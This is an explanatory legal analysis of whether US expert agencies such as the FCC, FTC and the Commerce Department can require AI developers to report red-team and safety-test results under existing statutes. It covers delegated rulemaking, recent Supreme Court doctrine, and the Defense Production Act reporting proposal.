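# Whether expert bodies can bind AI developers through rules made under existing laws

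## What is an enabling act, and what makes a rule made under it binding?

An enabling act is a statute that gives a named body the power to make binding rules on stated subjects. Legislatures pass these acts because they lack the time and knowledge to write every technical standard themselves. The US Congress, for example, left the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to decide how well a car must protect its passengers. The agency's staff run cars with crash-test dummies into walls, publish the data and set national standards, as the Associated Press describes in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Lawyers call such power delegated authority because an agency has it only if a legislature grants it.

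No US agency has a comparable power over AI models in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Congress had passed no law creating broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. Federal efforts had mostly involved applying existing powers, asking whether agencies needed more, and collecting voluntary commitments from companies. Congress wrote those existing powers with telephone carriers, exporters, advertisers and defence contractors in mind, so an official who wants to use one on an AI developer (a company that builds and trains models) has to show that it applies.

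### From statute to penalty

The Communications Act is an example of an enabling act. Congress used it to require telephone carriers to protect information about their customers, and to let an expert body, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), write rules to carry out the act. The FCC wrote those rules and fined AT&T and Verizon for selling access to their customers' location data without telling those customers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in the FCC's favour, as Bode (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt. The fines depended on the FCC's rules, which in turn depended on the power Congress gave the FCC in the act.

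Rules like the FCC's are legislative rules, meaning agency rules with the force of law. A valid one binds the public and the courts as much as a statute does, according to a statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2014). Most lawsuits over rules are about whether the rule is valid. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch*, a valid rule requires the agency to stay within the area that Congress delegated to it and to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules.

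The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and sets up no regulators. Congress creates each agency by statute, and the agency begins with only the powers in that statute, so it cannot act simply because it sees a need. The standard authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital*. In 1981 the US health secretary had tightened the limits on what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would pay hospitals. A court threw out the change because the secretary had not consulted the public first. In 1984 the department consulted the public, reissued the same limits and backdated them to 1981, so hospitals had to return money they had already received. The hospitals sued and won. The Supreme Court called it "axiomatic" that an agency can make legislative regulations only within the authority Congress has delegated,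 and it found nothing in the Medicare Act that allowed backdated cost limits.

The secretary had undoubted power over hospital payments, plenty of expertise and a plausible reason for the rule, but no power to make it retroactive. An agency that claims authority over AI developers could lose the same way, because authority over a company does not by itself include authority to make every demand of it.

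Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can also cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution, which takes effect if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law permits it (Congressional Research Service, *The Congressional Review Act*, 2024).

### Who counts as an expert body

Expert bodies differ greatly in what they can require. The FCC and the road-safety agency are regulators that can make rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, is a technical institute that measures things and publishes methods. It has no general power to impose those methods on private companies. The government's main team for testing AI models, until recently named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of this institute.

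Expert committees of judges, practising lawyers and academics draft the rules for federal lawsuits, including rules on what each side must disclose, and the Supreme Court adopts them under a statute called the Rules Enabling Act. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private standards body, has published a definition of a safe AI system. Its standards have legal force only if a legislature or regulator writes them into a law or rule, or if two parties write them into a contract.

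This is awkward for AI because the government's specialist model testers work in an institute that cannot compel developers to act, and the agencies with the power to do so developed to regulate other industries.

### One demand in four legal forms

In red-teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, such as helping with a weapon or breaking into a computer. Developers do this before release and keep records of what they find. If a government body tells a developer to send its red-team results, whether the developer has to comply depends on the legal form of the demand.

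If the agency issued the demand as a legislative rule, it would cover a class of companies, such as every developer that trains a model above a certain size. The agency would normally have to go through notice and comment first, which means publishing a proposed rule, taking comments from the public and answering them. The final rule would then bind every developer in the class. A developer that sent nothing would be breaking the law, and the agency could seek whatever penalty the enabling act provides without proving that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. The developer's best defence would be to challenge the rule itself.

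An order is addressed to a particular company and does not bind its competitors. According to the Congressional Research Service, rules usually govern the future conduct of an open-ended class, while orders settle a matter between an agency and specific parties and take effect on them at once. Courts look at what the agency has actually done and give little weight to what the agency calls it. Several agencies can already order companies to hand over information. The AI Now Institute, a research group, lists subpoenas and civil investigative demands, which enforcement agencies use to obtain existing documents or testimony. It also lists section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, study an industry without suspecting anyone of an offence. If a developer ignores a lawful order of this sort, the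 agency will probably go to court, where a judge can compel the developer to answer.

Guidance is an agency's statement of its views or plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) divides it into interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads a law, and policy statements, which describe how it plans to use its discretion. For example, if an agency published a document saying that it expects responsible developers to share red-team results, a developer could ignore it without committing an offence. To punish the developer, the agency would have to prove a breach of a statute or rule that already applied.

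In the summer of 2026, for example, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The duty not to deceive comes from the FTC Act itself, as the FTC (2026) acknowledged in its announcement, so the commission would still have to prove deception in each case. In Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), Noah Kenney, a consultant who commented on the proposal, described its real effect as "signaling and pressure."

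Guidance can put effective pressure on companies, and judges sometimes decide that a document described as guidance is binding in practice. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two cases about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the first, a document told EPA staff to recommend certain limits in mining permits. A federal appeals court declined to review it, partly because it didn't require companies to do anything and state authorities were free to ignore it. In the second, the same court reviewed a document on monitoring air pollution, despite its standard disclaimer that it was not binding, because state officials had to act on it and companies that needed permits would face the legal consequences. An agency that published "guidance" on red-team results and then penalised every developer that sent none would risk a similar court review.

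The demand could also be a term in a contract. A government department that buys access to a model can make delivery of the results a condition of the purchase. A developer that breaks the term risks losing the contract and perhaps paying damages, but commits no regulatory offence. A developer that doesn't take the contract has no duty to deliver the results. Voluntary agreements can be weaker still, because the parties may not provide any remedy for breach.

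The US government has relied heavily on this last form. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testers examine models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so all five major US labs were included, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. That is deeper access than many regulators could demand. But any of these companies could decline next time, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do.

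### Reporting, testing and permission

A reporting duty, such as "Send us your red-team results", obliges a developer to tell the government what it knows or has found. A developer that had done no red-teaming could comply by truthfully saying it had no results. An evaluation duty prevents this by requiring the developer to run the tests or let someone else run them. A licence requirement is stricter still, because the developer may not release the model until an official approves it.

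Legislatures grant these powers separately, so an agency can hold one without the others. Section 6(b) lets the FTC require reports and written answers to its questions. It does not let the commission make a company carry out a new safety test, or keep a product off the market until the commission is satisfied. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, can stop a company from marketing a new drug the agency has not approved. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's strength to its control over market entry. For AI, the institute found only scattered equivalents, such as the security certification that cloud services need before they can hold federal data.

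Reporting and testing are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If an agency uses a reporting form to ask for the results of a biological-weapons test in a set format, a company has a reason to run the test so that it can fill in the form. That might be useful to an agency with power only over reports, but it would also give a developer grounds to argue in court that the agency had in effect imposed a testing rule.

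President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in June 2026. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials finished the framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The Congressional Research Service observes that developers that join may face searching questions about their red-team results, and it leaves open whether Congress should make testing before release compulsory.

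### What a court asks

A developer that refuses to follow a rule and ends up in court can raise three questions, which judges tend to consider in this order.

1. Does the statute reach this company and this demand?
2. Did the agency make the rule in the right way, including any public consultation the law required?
3. Does the Constitution allow Congress to hand over the power at all?

Adler (2024), a law professor, argues that the Supreme Court has done little to limit what Congress may delegate and has concentrated on whether Congress delegated the power in the first place. Courts have also become harder to persuade that it did. Since 2024, they no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the text is ambiguous. Under the major questions doctrine, they also look for clear authority from Congress before letting an agency decide a matter of vast economic or political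 significance.

Courts have a practical reason to leave constitutional questions until last. A ruling that Congress may not delegate the power could invalidate other laws too, whereas a ruling that a statute does not cover AI developers defeats only one rule, and Congress can respond by amending the statute. This order is more a habit than a requirement, though. In the Medicare dispute, the 1981 limits were struck down because the department had skipped consultation, and the question of reach came up only when the department tried again. A developer can defeat a rule by winning on any one of the points it raises.

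### What "without new legislation" means

An expert body that acts without new legislation must rely on powers in statutes already in force, though it can use them to make new rules for new technology.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell an agency to use a power it already has, to use it sooner or to leave it alone, but it cannot create a power that no statute or constitutional provision gives. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a president's authority for such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. It found that neither authorized President Truman's order for the government to take over the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The standard wording of modern orders reflects this limit. For example, President Trump issued Order 14409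 under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and directed officials to implement it consistently with applicable law.

The FCC may become a test of this. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the commission to look into a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules (Broadband Breakfast, *State Attorneys General to FCC*, 2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said it would open a proceeding (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025). The standard would need a statute to support it, and TechFreedom (2025), a technology-policy think tank, had argued two months earlier that the FCC may regulate only communications services and that AI is not one. The FCC also has some "ancillary" authority to regulate matters it must deal with to carry out its statutory duties. TechFreedom argues that this authority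 must be tied to such a duty, and that it gives the FCC no more power over AI than over Netflix.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia made a similar argument in a related FCC inquiry into overriding state AI laws. They wrote that the commission could not plausibly claim jurisdiction over decisions made by software "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". The advocacy group Public Knowledge, in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, adds that a perceived federal policy gives an agency no actual authority. These are advocates' arguments and a court might disagree, but they come from quite different political directions and look strong. Carr can hold a proceeding and invite developers to comment, but the FCC could not fine a developer for failing to file a report unless the Communications Act imposed that duty or gave the commission the power to create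 it.

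## How do courts decide whether an old statute reaches AI developers?

Judges start with what the statute's words meant when Congress enacted them. Those words can cover products that Congress did not foresee. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), for example, the Supreme Court considered whether the Gun Control Act of 1968 applied to kits of parts that people buy online and assemble into untraceable "ghost guns". The act's definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a shot. Seven of the nine justices held that this covers at least some of the kits, so the government could require sellers to get a licence and put serial numbers on those kits.

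Many statutes fit AI developers less well. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as the transmission of information the user has chosen, "without change in the form or content". A phone call meets that definition, but a chatbot's answer doesn't appear to, because the user sends a question and gets back something new.

If a statute's wording is ambiguous, judges look at the rest of the statute, how Congress has used the same words elsewhere, and how the agency has used its authority under the statute over the years. Most agencies that lose could lose at this stage, before the court considers whether the issue is a major question.

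### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years agencies had an advantage in these disputes. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The federal fisheries service had ordered herring boats to pay for the observers it put on board, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the observers but didn't say who should pay for them in that fishery. Lower courts sided with the service, partly because they found its reading reasonable. Six justices sent the dispute back, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves, and that an ambiguous statute still has a best reading, which the court must find.

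The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, as a lightly regulated "information service" in 2018, and as a telecommunications service again in 2024. Under *Chevron*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the first two classifications even though they contradicted each other. In January 2025, after *Chevron* had been overruled, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reviewed the third without deferring to the FCC. It decided that broadband is an information service and threw out the 2024 order.

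Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and they tend to give it more weight if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. An agency that announces in 2026 that a 1934 statute covers AI models has neither advantage.

*Loper Bright* left agencies two kinds of latitude that matter for AI. One is discretion that Congress expressly gives an agency, for instance by telling it to define a term or to require whatever is "appropriate". The judge then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it sensibly, but doesn't choose the policy. For example, section 6(b) lets the FTC require companies whose business affects commerce to file reports "in such form as the Commission may prescribe". A judge would decide whether an AI developer is such a company, which is an easy question, and would leave the FTC much freedom over the report's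 layout and detail.

Courts also still defer to agencies on facts. If an agency finds that a certain model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, the judge asks whether the evidence supports the finding and whether the agency explained itself, without redoing the biology. The Supreme Court emphasised this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah, where it criticised a lower court for second-guessing the agency's technical choices. But this kind of expertise only helps an agency if Congress has given it jurisdiction over the company, which testing models can't establish.

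### The major questions doctrine

Courts sometimes require an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of great importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on carbon emissions from power stations. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had usually taken this to mean equipment or methods that a plant could use to run more cleanly, but in the 2015 rule it decided that the best system included producing less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sun. Six justices accepted that the word "system" could have this meaning, but said that such an important decision needed "clear congressional authorization", which the EPA lacked.

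The court gave several reasons for suspicion. The EPA had found a vast new power in a little-used section of an old statute. Congress had repeatedly considered similar programmes and declined to pass them. And the EPA had no special expertise in deciding how a country should generate its electricity. None of these is a fixed requirement, and the court has never given a figure above which a question becomes major.

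The known examples are large. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts listed the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt, a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and a ban on evictions with an economic impact of nearly $50 billion. In each case the government relied on general words. For example, the government based the vaccine mandate on a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions".

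### What the tariff decision adds

*Learning Resources* concerned the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 statute lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate … importation", among other steps. Trump used it to put a tariff of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145%. On 20 February 2026 the court held, by six votes to three, that the statute doesn't authorise any tariffs.

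All six justices agreed on a textual argument. The majority accepted that "regulate" is a broad word that covers much of what a government does every day. But it found no federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and it noted that Congress uses words such as "duty" when it wants to let presidents set tariffs. It also noted that IEEPA lists "regulate" alongside eight other verbs, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", none of which is a way of raising revenue. Justice Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and transactions in the provision, 98 of which plainly had nothing to do with revenue.

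The government replied that a president who may ban imports altogether must be able to do something milder, such as taxing them. The majority answered that a tariff differs from a ban "in kind, not degree". This could matter for AI, because an agency with the power to stop a transaction might argue that it can demand a safety test instead. After *Learning Resources*, the agency would do better to find words in its statute about tests, reports or conditions.

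The justices split three ways over the major questions doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains.

| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | The major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, and the president lacks clear authorisation |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
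| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The authorisation is clear, and the doctrine shouldn't cover foreign-affairs statutes like this one |

Only the argument from the text is therefore binding precedent. But the doctrine probably still has more than three votes, because Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito were all in the *West Virginia* majority and their objection in 2026 was mainly about foreign affairs. I expect a purely domestic rule for AI developers to face the doctrine in much the same form as before.

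The doctrine's supporters also disagree about what it is. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, counted four separate opinions that support it in different ways. Justice Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress, so an agency loses without a clear statement in the statute, even if its reading of the text is decent. Justice Barrett treats it as part of ordinary reading, because a sensible person doesn't expect Congress to hand over a huge power in vague language. An AI rule based on a natural reading of broad wording would have a better chance with Barrett than with Gorsuch.

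A statute's connection to foreign affairs could also matter. Roberts rejected an exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, but he left open whether one might apply to other powers that touch on foreign affairs. That leaves the government some room to argue for an exception when defending AI rules made under export-control law, an argument a purely domestic regulator would not have.

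### Which statutes look most promising?

In 2024, the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, surveyed existing statutes that the government might use to track and license advanced chips and the training and release of the most capable models. The survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that a full regime of this kind would almost certainly need new legislation, and that the executive should not normally create one without Congress anyway.

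The survey then ranked the statutes that might provide part of the authority needed. The Defense Production Act came first, followed by export controls, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer-protection powers. It rated a second group less promising, including the review of foreign investments, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and several statutes on biological and chemical weapons. This group also includes section 606(c) of the Communications Act, an emergency power of the president and the only part of that act on the list.

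LawAI ranked the statutes by relevance and estimated how likely the government was to use them. It did not estimate how likely rules made under them were to survive a lawsuit, because that would depend on the details of each rule. It also included some unlikely candidates for completeness.

Several of the survey's entries are out of date. It treated the Defense Production Act as already in use because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on it to demand reports from developers, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. *Loper Bright* has since made every ambiguous statute on the list a riskier basis for a rule. IEEPA can no longer be used for tariffs, but its other powers remain. The Supreme Court described those powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic ones engaged in foreign commerce, so using IEEPA on an American developer that only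 releases a model to American customers would be awkward.

The FTC has become bolder about its own powers. Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the commission's proposed policy statement of July 2026 takes a fairly aggressive view of how the law on deception applies to AI models, even though the White House had asked for the statement as part of a push to reduce regulation. Congress had still passed no general AI statute by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were going ahead with their own rules.

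### Working through the FCC's case

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) is a useful test of the method. Section 6 directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI developers that would override conflicting state laws. It doesn't require the FCC to adopt one, and it cites no part of the Communications Act that would allow the FCC to do so.

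The FCC had already said something about its powers in a related inquiry. The FCC's *Build America* (2025), which it issued on 30 September 2025, was mostly about the delays and fees that companies face when they want to lay cables along public roads. In one paragraph it asked whether state or local laws on AI might be "effectively prohibiting" companies from providing wireline telecommunications services. It relied on three provisions:

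- Section 253 bars state and local laws that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect.
- Section 201(b) requires carriers' charges and practices to be just and reasonable, and lets the FCC make rules to carry out the act.
- Section 303 gives the FCC broad powers over radio and wireless services.

None of these provisions appears, from its text, to give the FCC power over AI developers. Section 253 protects telecommunications services. Carr, the FCC's chairman, has described it as covering state laws that block "modern infrastructure", but Public Knowledge points out that those words aren't in the statute. Section 201(b) concerns carriers. State AI laws also seem unlikely to interfere with antennas.

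Another problem with section 253 is that it lets the FCC remove a state requirement but not replace it with a federal one. If the FCC persuaded a court that, say, a California disclosure law was holding up the construction of fibre networks, the state law would no longer apply, and developers would have no new duty to report anything.

The 23 attorneys general who objected to the inquiry in December 2025 included two Republicans, from Tennessee and Utah. They argued that the FCC had never read section 253 as covering state oversight of software. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), they also argued that AI is an information service, over which the FCC lacks authority, and that the FCC's single question was too vague to support any agency action. They added that states are often the first to hear consumer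 complaints and should stay free to act on them.

The point about vagueness had some practical importance because the FCC maintains that it can issue declaratory rulings on section 253 without waiting for a company to complain about a particular law. According to PYMNTS, the states asked the FCC to abandon any such ruling on AI.

#### The best case for the FCC

Phone and internet companies use AI to manage traffic, catch fraud and process permits. Supporters of the inquiry argue that a state law that made this impossible could, in principle, stop a company from providing its service. INCOMPAS, a trade association for network companies, wanted the FCC to look at such laws and called the idea "targeted" because it "does not regulate AI models writ large", Broadband Breakfast reported. The FCC has won with a broad reading of section 253 before. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld most of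 its limits on how cities could treat small wireless antennas, although courts still deferred to agencies then.

INCOMPAS's argument depends on leaving developers out. But the standard in Order 14365 would apply to AI models themselves, so the FCC would need a different argument to support that standard.

The FCC might start with its ancillary authority, which it has used to override state rules on internet telephone calls, but courts have limited that authority. Public Knowledge cites a case in which an appeals court struck down an FCC rule requiring television sets to include copy protection, because the FCC's power did not extend to what a device does after it has received the broadcast. An AI model that writes an essay is even further from the transmission. The group adds that AI delivered over broadband may not even meet the act's definition of an information service, which requires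 delivery "via telecommunications", because broadband is now itself an information service.

The FCC has applied its statutes to AI at least once, ruling in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on automated phone calls. That was a natural reading of the word, and it put the duty on callers. A similarly narrow reporting rule might survive in court. Section 218 of the Communications Act lets the FCC obtain the information it needs from carriers, so it could plausibly ask a phone company what AI it uses to route emergency calls and how the company tested it. Some developers would then have to supply test results to keep the phone company as a customer. But the rule wouldn't reach developers with no such customers, so it would fall well short of a federal standard for AI models.

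#### Where the proceeding stands

The FCC does not appear to have started the proceeding that Carr promised in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (29 November 2026) reviewed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws and listed an executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement, but no action by the FCC. The FCC may not be late, because its 90 days start when the government publishes a list of objectionable state laws under section 4 of the order, and there is no sign of that list.

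The FCC's separate inquiry into cables has led to a proposed rule, *Build America* (2026), but none of the rule's four main proposals concerns AI laws. The rule, proposed in June, would give states and cities 120 days to decide on permits and limit their fees. It also deals with payments in kind and with networks that carry several services. The second round of comments closed on 5 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026).

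### Is a reporting duty a major question?

If the FCC adopted a reporting standard, developers would probably argue that the standard raised a major question and that the FCC had misread the statute. It isn't obvious that they'd be right about the major question.

A reporting duty is small by the standards of the earlier cases. It might apply to half a dozen companies, most of which already test their models and publish some of the results. Reporting more results would cost far less than the billions at stake in *West Virginia*, and no company would have to close a plant or withhold a product. Agencies routinely collect information from businesses, and the major questions doctrine is meant for exceptional cases, so it can't apply to every new reporting requirement.

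Developers have a good answer, because courts consider the power an agency claims as well as how it has used that power so far. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, and power companies met its national emissions target anyway. The Supreme Court still found a major question because of what the EPA's reading of the statute would have allowed the agency to do next. If the FCC could demand reports from AI developers because their products travel over networks, it could demand them from almost any business with a website.

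Courts also consider whether the government has used the claimed power before. Roberts found it "telling" that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and Kagan, who didn't apply the doctrine, made a similar point about eight presidents. This argument is weaker for AI, because the FCC couldn't have asked for red-team results before developers produced them. But software companies have existed for decades, and the FCC has not claimed a general power to make them report on their products.

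The most vulnerable part of the FCC's standard is the part about state laws. In the eviction case, the Supreme Court said it expects "exceedingly clear language" from Congress before an agency significantly alters the balance between federal and state power. Congress has also been debating this subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill, and a later attempt to put one into a defence bill also failed, as Moriarty recounts. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would limit new state duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A court could reasonably conclude that the FCC was trying to settle a question Congress had kept for itself. A federal reporting duty that left state laws alone would avoid much of this problem.

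A licensing rule that forbade developers to release models without approval would give an agency control over a whole industry. The current court is very unlikely to find that power in a general word such as "regulate". Even LawAI, which was looking hard for ways to use existing law, thought a comprehensive licensing rule would need a new law from Congress.

The answer depends on the statute as much as on the burden. Section 6(b) expressly allows the FTC to require reports, which gives a court the clear authorisation it would want even if it thought the question was major. The FCC has no comparable wording for AI developers and would probably lose on an ordinary reading of its statute, even without the major questions doctrine. The closest cases will be reporting rules under statutes that clearly allow agencies to collect information but have never supported such continuous or detailed reporting.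 An agency defending such a rule would be wise not to make a model's release depend on the report. If a developer had to wait for officials to accept its report before launching a model, a judge would have good reason to treat the report as a licence application.

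## Can the Defense Production Act make developers report their safety tests?

The US government has already used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers report on their models. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could direct industry during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that three parts of it survive. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and other money to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power in section 705 to obtain information from businesses. Any duty to report safety tests would rest on section 705.

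### From an executive order to a proposed rule

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In section 4.2 he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The companies had to report their training runs, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their red-team results. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

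Biden's order instructed the Commerce Department to act, but the department's power to do so came from the DPA. A 2012 order had already delegated section 705 authority to the department, which had passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau enforces export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military.

On 26 January 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order, the bureau began by sending a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. It didn't write a rule first, because section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". No developer appears to have sued, so no court has decided whether section 705 covers AI models.

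Biden had asked for ongoing reports, which a single survey couldn't provide, so on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made developers report every quarter. It took comments until 11 October.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the quarterly reporting duty never began. The revocation removed the order's instruction to the bureau but left the DPA and the 2012 delegation in place, and the bureau could use them to send developers another survey without a new executive order.

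### What developers would have had to report

Under the proposed rule, a company had to notify the bureau if it did either of these things or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run that used more than 10²⁶ computational operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications
- acquire or build a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second.

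A cluster running at the hardware threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The bureau planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The first notice could be a short email. The bureau would then send detailed questions, with these deadlines:

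| What the company had to do | When |
|---|---|
| Notify the bureau of training runs and clusters, including plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the bureau's questions | Within 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | Within 7 days, unless it asked for more time |
| Confirm that it had nothing to report | Every quarter for seven quarters after its last notice |

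The bureau had to ask each company about its training and how it protected that training from attackers, the ownership and security of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, including anything the company had done to improve those results. It also had to ask for other information about safety, reliability and risks to national security. It was particularly interested in whether models could help people outside governments obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate themselves. The bureau had to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence, so the public would not normally have seen them.

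The reporting burden was small. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024 and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

The proposed rule set no penalty, but the DPA makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to provide information required under section 705. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and a court can also impose up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model. The threat of prosecution probably matters more, especially to the executives who would have to sign the answers.

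A developer might have had a technical defence under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which bars the government from penalising anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. The bureau intended to use its existing number for industrial surveys, which mostly cover topics such as employment, supply chains and research. A developer could have argued that the budget office had never approved questions about biological weapons under that number. The bureau's best answer was that some of its surveys already included non-standard questions tailored to the industry being surveyed.

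### Which of two developers would have to report?

Suppose the rule had taken effect. Harrow, an invented American company, rents all its computers. In March it decides to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in August. The notice due on 15 April must cover its plans up to 15 October, so Harrow has to report the run about four months before it starts. The bureau then sends its questions. If Harrow has red-teamed an earlier model that meets the rule's definition, it must hand over the results. If it has done no red-teaming, it can comply by saying so.

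Pell, another invented American company, trains its models more efficiently. Training its newest model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations on Pell's own cluster, which has a top speed of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Pell's red team finds that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. Pell has no duty to notify the bureau, because both figures are below the thresholds. The model may well meet the rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the duty to notify depends on computing power, not test results.

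If Pell tripled the speed of its cluster, it would have to report the cluster under the rule, and the bureau would then also ask about its red-team results. Until then, the bureau would receive reports from Harrow, which may have nothing alarming to disclose, but not from Pell.

Computing power has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training begins, while nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The bureau also expected to update the thresholds as the technology changed. Section 705 itself has no threshold, so the bureau could have sent Pell a survey directly, as it did with other developers in January 2024, if it had known that Pell was worth asking.

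### Does section 705 allow the government to order a test?

Section 705 lets the president obtain information, take sworn testimony, require people to keep records and submit reports, and inspect records, premises and property. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* extends these powers to "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the DPA. The section also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

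None of this wording mentions requiring a company to run tests. Congress has used different words when it wanted to require them. In the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, one section lets the Environmental Protection Agency make chemical companies test a substance, and another lets it require records and reports. A judge who compared the two statutes would probably conclude that section 705 gives only the power to require reports.

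The bureau seems to have taken the same view. In explaining its proposed rule, it asked for the results of red-team tests that "the company has conducted". Biden's order went a little further, calling for models' results in tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was going to write. Developers might have felt some pressure to follow that guidance, but the order did not require them to run any tests.

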